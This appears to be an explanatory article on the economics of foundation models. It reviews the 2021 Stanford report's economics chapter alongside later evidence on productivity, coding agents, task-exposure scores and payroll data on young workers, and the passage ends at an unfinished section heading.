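# Foundation models, productivity, jobs and inequality: Stanford's economics chapter and the evidence since

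## What the Stanford report said about the economy

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because one model can help write advertisements, computer programs and clinical notes, economists have asked how these models will affect total economic output, wages and employment, and who will receive the resulting income.

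Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, in a report with more than 100 authors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) surveyed what the models could do, how they worked and what harm they might cause. The economics chapter, section 5.5, is about three pages long and was written by Zanele Munyikwa, Mina Lee and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They expected the models to raise productivity substantially. They did not predict who would gain, which they thought depended on the choices of technologists, policymakers, managers and workers.

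The version most readers now find is a July 2022 revision. It differs from the original in at least one way that matters for dating the claims, since a sentence on concentrated ownership cites Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay written after the report first appeared. The revision also discloses that the center received funding from Google and Microsoft, both large developers of such models, and states that the money was not directly related to the report.

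### A general-purpose technology in the making

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that developers can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. Their examples include Google's language model BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3. The breadth comes from self-supervision, a training method in which the model learns from the data itself, for instance by predicting a missing word from the words around it. This method doesn't need hand-labeled examples, whose cost had kept earlier training sets small. There are two main ways to adapt the model. A developer can train it further on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning), or, with a model like GPT-3, a user can describe the task in ordinary language. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished and somebody else has to build the product on top of it.

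This division of labor between one shared model and many products is what led Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson to call foundation models a general-purpose technology, in the company of the steam engine and electricity. The concept comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, who gave such technologies three marks:

- pervasiveness, meaning that many industries use the technology as an input;
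- improvement over time;
- complementary innovations, meaning that each advance in the technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it.

In 2021 the models lacked the first of these marks, and the chapter conceded that they "may not be pervasive at the moment". It still included them, based on the other two marks and on signs that they would become pervasive. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, and it could take on tasks from a description alone, which GPT-2's designers had not anticipated. Researchers were already applying similar methods to images, speech, proteins and molecules. Google's search engine used BERT, and GitHub had released Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model.

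US surveys since then mostly support the forecast, although they count AI of every kind and their results depend heavily on the question asked. According to Census Bureau data in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% had by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%, so the two series should not be joined. Larger firms are also much more likely to report using AI. In the figures to October 2026 charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees did so, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

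Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, checked generative AI, which produces text, images or code, against all three marks and found "suggestive evidence" that it qualifies. On pervasiveness, they cite a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which half of US workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. On improvement, they cite better algorithms and cheaper hardware, with the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips falling by about 24% a year between 2007 and 2024. They count chat interfaces, programming assistants and AI agents as complementary innovations. Their main reservation is that, while companies that were digital from the start can adopt the technology without much reorganization, the size and timing of the gains at other companies will depend on how quickly they reorganize.

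The Stanford chapter leaves out a related warning from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory. The inventors of a general-purpose technology and the firms that apply it depend on each other's investment, and if they deal only at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late". A technology can therefore have all three marks and still not bring fast growth.

### Productivity and the rate of growth

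Productivity is output per unit of input, adjusted for quality, so a more interesting novel written in the same number of hours counts as a gain. Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson give the examples of a company that lowers input by needing fewer copywriter hours for each advertisement and a software developer who raises output by writing more code in the same time.

The ratio improves in both cases, but the effect on employment can differ, because the number of workers a firm needs equals its total output divided by output per worker. Suppose ten developers each complete ten features a year, and an AI tool doubles their pace. If customers still want only 100 features, the firm needs five developers. If cheaper software leads customers to want 300, it needs fifteen. Employment rises when demand grows by a larger factor than productivity does. The report states this condition loosely (output must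 grow enough) and does not try to establish which occupations would meet it.

The chapter has little direct evidence of productivity gains, as one would expect in 2021. It cites an autocomplete system for clinical notes that cut the keystrokes needed to enter clinical concepts by 67%. This is a machine-learning result rather than a test of foundation models in particular, and typing is only a small part of a doctor's work.

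The Stanford report used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to indicate how much work foundation models might affect. About 13% of occupations had a primary task related to writing, and their total wage bill (annual salary multiplied by the number of people employed) was more than $675 billion. That figure includes everything people in these occupations earn, not just their pay for writing, and it doesn't show whether AI would replace that work or improve it. It also leaves out effects beyond language, which the report anticipated in diagnostic imaging, graphic design and music. Later researchers have built more detailed measures that score occupations task by task.

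All of this concerns the level of productivity. The authors also make a more ambitious claim, which they call "still speculative", that foundation models could raise productivity's rate of growth by helping people invent things such as variants of drug molecules, new software and new business processes. In an economy where output per hour grows by 1.5% a year, a technology that raises the level once by 10% leaves output per hour 10% higher than it would otherwise have been in every later year. A technology that instead raises the growth rate to 2% adds less at first, but its effect overtakes the one-off gain after about 19 years and the gap then keeps widening.

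Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use three earlier inventions to illustrate how generative AI might affect productivity growth. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, kept growth going for longer because it prompted one round of new products after another. The compound microscope also kept growth going for longer, by making research more efficient. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

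For the theory behind the growth claim, Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson appeal to the economist Paul Romer, whose models treat ideas as non-rival: one person's use of a design leaves just as much of it for everyone else, which is untrue of a machine or an hour of labor. In Romer's 1990 model, new ideas arrive at a rate

dA/dt = δ · H · A,

where A is the stock of existing ideas, H is the skilled labor engaged in research and δ is how productive that labor is. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δH. Anything that permanently raises δ therefore raises growth permanently, and a tool that helps researchers to find ideas would do exactly that. The chapter's authors go a step further and suggest that foundation models may resemble "meta-ideas", or ideas about how to have ideas.

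The analogy holds only in part. A trained model is non-rival, since any number of people can use copies of it, but the chips and electricity needed to run those copies are rival. Even though the model is non-rival, its owner can keep others out or charge them for access, so the growth argument comes back to who owns the models.

Even large gains might not show up in official statistics, according to the authors, because many inputs and outputs are hard to measure, especially quality. Gross domestic product (GDP) and price indexes therefore miss part of what changes. General-purpose technologies make the problem worse. Over years or even decades, they alter the set of goods that an economy produces, so statisticians have no stable basket to compare. As an example of how long this can take, Baily and colleagues note that the foundations of modern computing were in place by the end of the 1940s,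 but the surge in productivity that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years later.

The argument is reasonable, but it makes the central forecast harder to refute, because flat productivity figures can always be attributed to delay or poor measurement. The authors also wrote that the statistics would miss costs of foundation models as well as benefits, so the unmeasured effects need not amount to a net gain.

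### Wages and employment

Even if average income rises, "there is no economic law that guarantees everyone will benefit," Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson wrote. One reason is that foundation models will affect some tasks far more than others, but the main one is that a productive technology can either increase or reduce demand for labor.

In the chapter's analysis, the effect of foundation models on workers depends on how people use the technology. Automation, the use of AI to do a task in place of a worker, tends to reduce demand for the people who did that task, which lowers their employment and wages. Augmentation, the use of AI to help a worker do a task, tends to increase demand for that worker. Creating new tasks also tends to increase demand for workers. In its example from aviation, the airplane created the occupation of airline pilot, and the jet engine, which still needed a pilot,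 then raised the demand for pilots further.

That argument describes only a tendency. In the earlier example, the fifteen developers and the five both used a tool that augmented them, and the two cases differed in how much software customers wanted. Augmentation can therefore shrink an occupation when demand is limited. Automating one task can also enlarge an occupation, if it makes the final product cheap enough and people still perform the remaining tasks. Knowing whether a firm automates or augments is useful, but it isn't enough to predict what will happen to the firm's workforce.

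The report did make one forecast here, that foundation models would augment people in many creative settings rather than replace them, because the models still had serious limitations when left to do open-ended writing or design alone. It added that for people and models to work together smoothly, interfaces would have to improve and models would have to become more reliable and easier to understand.

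This forecast about work relied on limitations of the models that were already becoming outdated. The study that the authors cite for those limitations dates from 2019, a year before GPT-3. By 2026, Baily and colleagues were describing programming agents that read and change files on their own, where earlier assistants had suggested single lines of code. The forecast may still be right, since a firm may keep people in charge of work that a model could do alone, but the reason given for it in 2021 is now weak.

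Not everyone who worked on the Stanford report shared this expectation. In the next chapter, on ethics, Kathleen Creel, Dallas Card and their co-authors warned that the models may replace work that many people find meaningful, such as graphic design and writing.

### Ownership and the questions left open

Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson argued that large companies held most of the data and models, and that this could concentrate decision-making power and reduce everyone else's income and opportunities. They expected open-source projects to counter this somewhat, but thought a large gap between private and open models would probably remain because training takes so much data and computing power.

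The economics chapter also briefly discusses job quality. Foundation models might make work more satisfying by taking over its repetitive parts, or less satisfying by speeding it up until people burn out.

The chapter ends with three questions for the people whose decisions will shape the outcome. How can society use foundation models to raise productivity? Can developers build models that enhance creativity and speed up innovation? Will the benefits and the right to control the models go to a few people or many?

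The authors did not quantify their answers, including how much wages or employment would change. They gave no dates and proposed no policies, even though they counted policymakers among those responsible. They fairly described the chapter as short and incomplete, so most of its claims concern only the direction of an effect and the conditions for it. The chapter's only economy-wide figure, the $675 billion wage bill, measures pay at the time in the occupations it covers.

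## Productivity, from one customer-support firm to the whole economy

The Stanford chapter had almost no field evidence for its claim that foundation models would raise productivity, and one of its authors later helped supply some. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents working for a Fortune 500 business-software company as it introduced an AI assistant. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025, with slightly different estimates from the first draft.

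### An assistant for support agents

The assistant monitored customers' chats and suggested replies in real time. The human agent stayed responsible for the conversation and could edit or ignore any suggestion, so the tool was augmentation in the chapter's sense. It ran on GPT-3, a leading example in the Stanford report, and was far less capable than the systems companies can buy today.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, so at any given time some agents had it and others were still waiting. Researchers could then compare how the two groups' output changed over the same period. Suppose agents who receive the tool go from 2.0 to 2.4 resolved issues an hour, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1. The waiting group's gain reflects whatever was affecting everyone, such as a run of easy problems, and the remaining 0.3 of the first group's gain is the estimated effect of the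 tool. Comparing changes also removes the effect of lasting differences between agents. The method assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the tool. The estimate would be misleading if, for instance, managers had given the assistant first to people who were already improving quickly.

Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Agents spent less time on each chat, handled more chats an hour and resolved a slightly larger share of them. The increase was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became a little faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

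Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think the tool spread the habits of good agents to other agents. A model trained on past conversations can learn what effective agents do differently, even if nobody has written it down as rules, and suggest similar replies to newcomers. The chats fit this account, because low-skill agents began to write more like high-skill ones. It would also explain why the best agents gained so little, since the tool's advice was much like what they already did. The benefit was largest for fairly rare problems, where an agent had little experience but the model still had enough examples to learn from.

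When software outages stopped the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before getting it. The effect was strongest among those who had used it longer and followed its advice closely, which makes ordinary practice on the job a less likely explanation.

We can't infer what happens to pay from a smaller gap in output within one job. The study had no data on wages, the company's total demand for labor or the skills of the people it hired. A company whose novices perform almost as well as its veterans might hire more novices, pay a smaller premium for experience, or look for a system that can replace both groups. In the longer term, later models will also have fewer good examples to learn from if the top agents stop writing their own answers. These agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of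 their work.

The results were favorable for job quality, a question the chapter had left open. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit.

### Software developers, with and without AI

The results were very different when experts worked on projects they knew well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, to complete 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

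Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists whom METR asked for predictions expected a 39% cut. Errors this large are a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including programming agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in completion time (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%) both include no effect.

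METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would forbid it on half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If AI would halve the time needed for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and not affect the other seven, total time would fall by 15%. But if the developer submits only those seven, the trial will find no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Some participants had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

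Time saved can also exaggerate the benefit. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) separated speed from value, partly because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest field study of coding agents, found this gap between activity and useful output. It used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each developer who adopted an AI tool was matched with someone similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

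Much less of this reached users. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more software releases. New apps have become more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. If writing code takes half of a project's time, writing it instantly would at most double the pace. The study is observational, relies mostly on public projects and leaves out software that companies build for internal use, so 30% is a rough guide to economic output, though a better one than 180%.

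### From task savings to national productivity

Economists have a simple method for turning savings on individual tasks into an estimate for a whole economy. It rests on Hulten's theorem, which implies that a productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity roughly in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. A tool that makes a task 20% cheaper matters little if the task accounts for a thousandth of output. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the version that Daron Acemoglu used in 2024 and that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same year:

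TFP gain = output share of exposed tasks × share of those tasks profitable to automate × cost saving × labor share.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. The first two terms give the share of the economy's work that AI will take on. The third is the average saving on that work. The labor share is included because the saving applies only to labor costs, which are part of total costs.

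| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output share of exposed tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share profitable to automate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Most of the tenfold gap comes from different estimates of how much work AI will reach. Putting Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure into Acemoglu's calculation raises the gain from 0.66% to 2.0%, and adding their figure for profitable tasks raises it to 4.3%. Their higher cost saving takes it to 6.4%, and the labor share accounts for the small remainder. The formula multiplies these inputs, so disagreements that each look moderate compound when they run in the same direction.

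The new evidence bears on three of the four. Exposure has probably risen since 2024, because models can now complete longer software tasks, but exposure scores measure what AI could speed up, not what people use it for. The share of tasks worth automating should be rising too, because AI is becoming cheaper to run. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. Neither trend gives a new number for the formula, and recent work has not narrowed the range much. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider affected shares from 20% to 50% for 2030.

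The cost saving is harder to judge. A support agent who resolves 15% more issues an hour spends about 13% less time on each, roughly half of Acemoglu's 27%. For developers using coding agents, the saving depends on whether one counts commits or releases. If their hours stayed the same, 180% more commits means 64% less labor per commit, well above both assumptions, but 30% more releases means only 23% less labor per release. So the evidence from finished software does not yet justify raising Acemoglu's figure, even in the occupation where AI has advanced furthest.

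The formula covers less than the chapter's claims do. It estimates the gain in the level of productivity from doing existing tasks more cheaply, and leaves out new products and faster research. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) calls Acemoglu's estimate deliberately conservative.

### What the national statistics show so far

US productivity growth has picked up. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), estimates that output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% a year since mid-2022. The difference of 0.7 percentage points a year happens to be close to the 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply for TFP. Acemoglu's inputs imply 0.07 points, which would be too small to detect in the quarterly figures.

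AI is unlikely to have caused the initial pickup, which began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small. Syverson points to another possible cause, the surge in new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased. In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. But they think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

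AI could still have begun to contribute after the pickup started. If so, productivity should have accelerated more in industries that use AI heavily, such as information and finance, than in those that use it little, such as construction. Economic Innovation Group data show a relationship in that direction, but it is too weak to rule out chance. It becomes more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI. Syverson warns against relying heavily on a result that depends on dropping one industry that doesn't fit the pattern.

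Companies report little effect from AI so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of firms were using AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. Much of the use was light, and the executives themselves averaged an hour and a half a week.

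The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.25% in the United States. The 1.4% figure is a little under 0.5% a year, closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's, though the executives were forecasting sales per employee and the economists were estimating TFP. The executives also expected to employ 0.7% fewer people as a result of AI, while US employees expected a 0.5% increase at their firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed another group of executives, found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, and smaller ones expected modest growth.

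Managers' forecasts deserve some caution, given how badly the developers METR studied misjudged their own experience. Public statements deserve more caution, because companies have reason to impress investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on investor calls.

### Why the gains may come late

Syverson's main reason for patience is the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and often reorganize. Standard accounts treat this investment only as a cost, so productivity looks lower than it is while the work is under way.

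If a firm with 100 employees who each produce one unit a day moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, measured output falls to 90 units a day, and output per employee falls by 10%. Statisticians would have counted an office building as output if those ten people had built one, but they don't count a better organization. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and the firm makes, say, 120 units a day. Statisticians then overstate the productivity gain, because they credit the whole increase to productivity when part of it is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

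For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade. The software evidence suggests that the missing investment today might include changes to how firms review and release code. If those steps hold back the gains from AI-written code, buying a better model won't be enough.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat small measured effects as proof that AI does little. It can't show that large gains are coming, because a technology with no future benefits would also absorb time and money at first. If American firms are in the early part of the curve, the theory would predict a dip, so something else must be producing the faster growth in the recent US figures. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where on the curve the economy is.

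### Faster research and the rate of growth

Everything so far concerns the level of productivity. The chapter also makes a more speculative claim about productivity's rate of growth, and much has happened since that bears on it. Carollo and colleagues cite two signs that AI is already speeding up research: OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, a system that researchers use to study proteins.

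AI research is probably the most closely studied case. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

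This is a striking result for a single company, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main measure is an index of benchmark scores, and nobody knows how much economic output an extra point corresponds to. When METR included models from other developers in the analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

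Korinek and his co-authors expect little of this to reach the wider economy soon. In a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the same company, they calculate that faster research will raise labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. One reason is that research includes physical tasks, which AI can't do in their model. A chemist may get ideas for new compounds in minutes and still need months to make and test them. Mathematics doesn't have this constraint, and AI research has less of it because its experiments run on computers.

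The other reason lies in their theory of growth. In the Romer model that the Stanford chapter relied on, a permanent increase in research productivity raises the growth rate forever. Korinek's model follows later work by Charles Jones, one of his co-authors, in which new ideas become harder to find as the existing stock grows. In simplified form,

dA/dt = δ · H · A^φ, with φ less than 1,

where A is again the stock of ideas, H is research labor and δ is its productivity. The growth rate is then δH/A^(1−φ). An increase in δ speeds up growth at first, but the larger stock of ideas that results gradually slows it again. The economy ends up with a higher level of technology and the same long-run growth rate, and by 2030 only a small part of even that gain would have arrived.

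Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, which could loosen the physical constraint, and some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. If AI helps build better AI, which then automates more of the research, progress could accelerate well beyond what they calculate. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the first step has begun.

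## Which jobs are exposed and what payroll records show

To gauge the reach of foundation models, the Stanford chapter noted that 13% of occupations have a primary task related to writing. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) instead scored each occupation's exposure task by task in *GPTs are GPTs*, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. Economists now often group jobs by these scores and compare how employment has changed in each group.

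### Scoring jobs task by task

The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, took 19,265 tasks from the O\*NET database. For each one, they wanted to know whether a language model could cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. Human raters and, separately, an early version of GPT-4 chose between three labels:

- directly exposed, if a model could do this on its own, through a chat window such as ChatGPT's;
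- exposed with software, if it would take additional software built on top of the model;
- unexposed, if neither would be enough.

An occupation's β score is the share of its tasks that are directly exposed plus half the share that are exposed with software. If a job has ten tasks, of which 3 are directly exposed, 4 are exposed with software and 3 are unexposed, then

β = (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5.

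By this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the half weight given to software-dependent tasks, which Eloundou and her co-authors chose because somebody still has to build the software. It falls to 2.4% if those tasks count for nothing and rises to about 50% if they count in full.

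Exposure is higher in better-paid work. In the jobs that need the most preparation, where the median worker earned about $81,000 a year, 26% of workers were in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. In the jobs that need the least, where the median was about $30,000, no workers were in such occupations. Industrial robots, by contrast, mainly affected manual work.

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure to cover both AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, so a high score doesn't predict which will happen. The developers in the earlier example would have the same score whether their firm shrank or grew.

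### Exposure compared with actual use

If the scores are accurate, people should use AI most in the jobs that rank highest. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using four US surveys of about 5,000 people each between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they used generative AI for. Differences in β accounted for about 40% of the variation in use across occupations and 34% across tasks.

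In an analysis by Bick and colleagues, a version of the score that counts software-dependent tasks in full predicted that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 8% did. For chief executives it predicted 52%, and 80% did. Bick and colleagues suggest that fixed procedures and rules on confidential data hold clerical workers back, while people with more autonomy can adopt the tools when they like. AI use also varies a great deal among people doing the same work. The task explained about 11% of the variation in whether someone used AI for it, and the task and the person together explained 44%.

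The prediction for customer service representatives was also well above the survey result, at 61% compared with 30%. But a survey of workers would not detect a chatbot that answers customers before any employee sees the question, which is the kind of use most likely to reduce employment.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory use usage logs from Anthropic's model Claude to build a measure called observed exposure. They count a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Use that assists a worker gets half the weight of use that automates the task. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Customer service representatives had the second-highest observed exposure of all occupations,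 after programmers, and companies increasingly send the representatives' main tasks to Claude through their own software.

Logs cover a company's customers, who are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but account for 3.4% of US jobs. When they reweighted log-based measures to match the workforce, the estimated relationship with employment shrank by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot and 93% for Claude.

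Zanele Munyikwa, who co-wrote the Stanford chapter, is now among those who warn against relying on the 2023 scores. In *AI Exposure Scores* (June 2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues object that the scores describe the models of early 2023 and American job descriptions, and that they treat a job as a list of separate tasks, which leaves out judgment, trust and the work of fitting tasks together. They also cite an experiment in which three newer models applied the original test, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the model. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues would combine several measures and keep updating them.

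These are serious objections to using a score as a forecast for a particular occupation or country. They matter less for comparing large groups of jobs, because then the ranking of occupations only has to be roughly right.

### Young workers in the ADP payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made such a comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by β and divided them into fifths.

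They found no sign of broad job loss. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among the youngest workers, aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. There was no similar shortfall among workers aged 35 to 49, whose employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

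The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs relative to their employment in other jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Their employment fell about 11% in exposed jobs and rose about 10% in the others. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of this age group's employment at the start, so its total employment fell by about 2% (0.57 × 0.89 + 0.43 × 1.10 = 0.98). The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did young workers elsewhere.

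The study also bears on the Stanford chapter's distinction between automation and augmentation (which Brynjolfsson and colleagues now call complementary use). They compared changes in each occupation's employment with Anthropic's classification of how people use Claude for the occupation's tasks. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with employment in this age group, but was associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

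That is the pattern one would expect from the chapter, but the evidence is indirect. The logs have the bias that Yin and Ogut describe, and they show only what people ask Claude to do, not how employers respond.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, most importantly in education. They tested several explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of jobs at firms with records going back to 2018.

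| Adjustment | Shortfall for ages 22 to 25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Controlling for interest rates or remote work alone changes the gap little, but controlling for education halves it. The final estimate is not statistically significant. Its standard error is 5.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3 points.

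The authors reply that education may be part of how AI affects work. Language models are good at knowledge that people can write down and schools can teach, so adjusting for education may remove some of AI's effect. The gap also appears among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a slump in graduate hiring would not explain. But where more than 70% have degrees, more and less exposed occupations have had fairly similar trends. The AI explanation does not easily account for this, because many of the most exposed jobs are in this group.

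The timing of the decline is another difficulty. Compared with the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress the remaining 17 because a return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back to its old level, but the gap has kept widening for more than three years.

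Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, doubt that ChatGPT's release is a useful dividing line. They found that workers in exposed occupations became more likely to claim unemployment insurance from early 2022, months before the release, and that the increase then leveled off. The increase closely followed interest rates, and after accounting for rates, exposure explained almost nothing more about the period since ChatGPT. In LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before late 2022.

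The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Unemployment insurance claims come from people who have lost a job, while the payroll study found a shortfall in hiring, and graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim. Higher interest rates could well have started the slowdown, but they are a less convincing explanation for why it continued through June 2026, long after rates had peaked.

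The ADP firms may also be unrepresentative. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The authors attribute part of the difference to a change in the survey's population weights, and without weights the survey's gap is 4.7 points. They also acknowledge that the ADP sample leans toward large firms, so some exposed jobs for young people may have moved to smaller ones.

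Earlier versions of the study emphasized estimates that remove shocks affecting a whole firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to the method since the team improved its data processing. The 19% figure does not remove firm-wide shocks.

### Evidence from other sources

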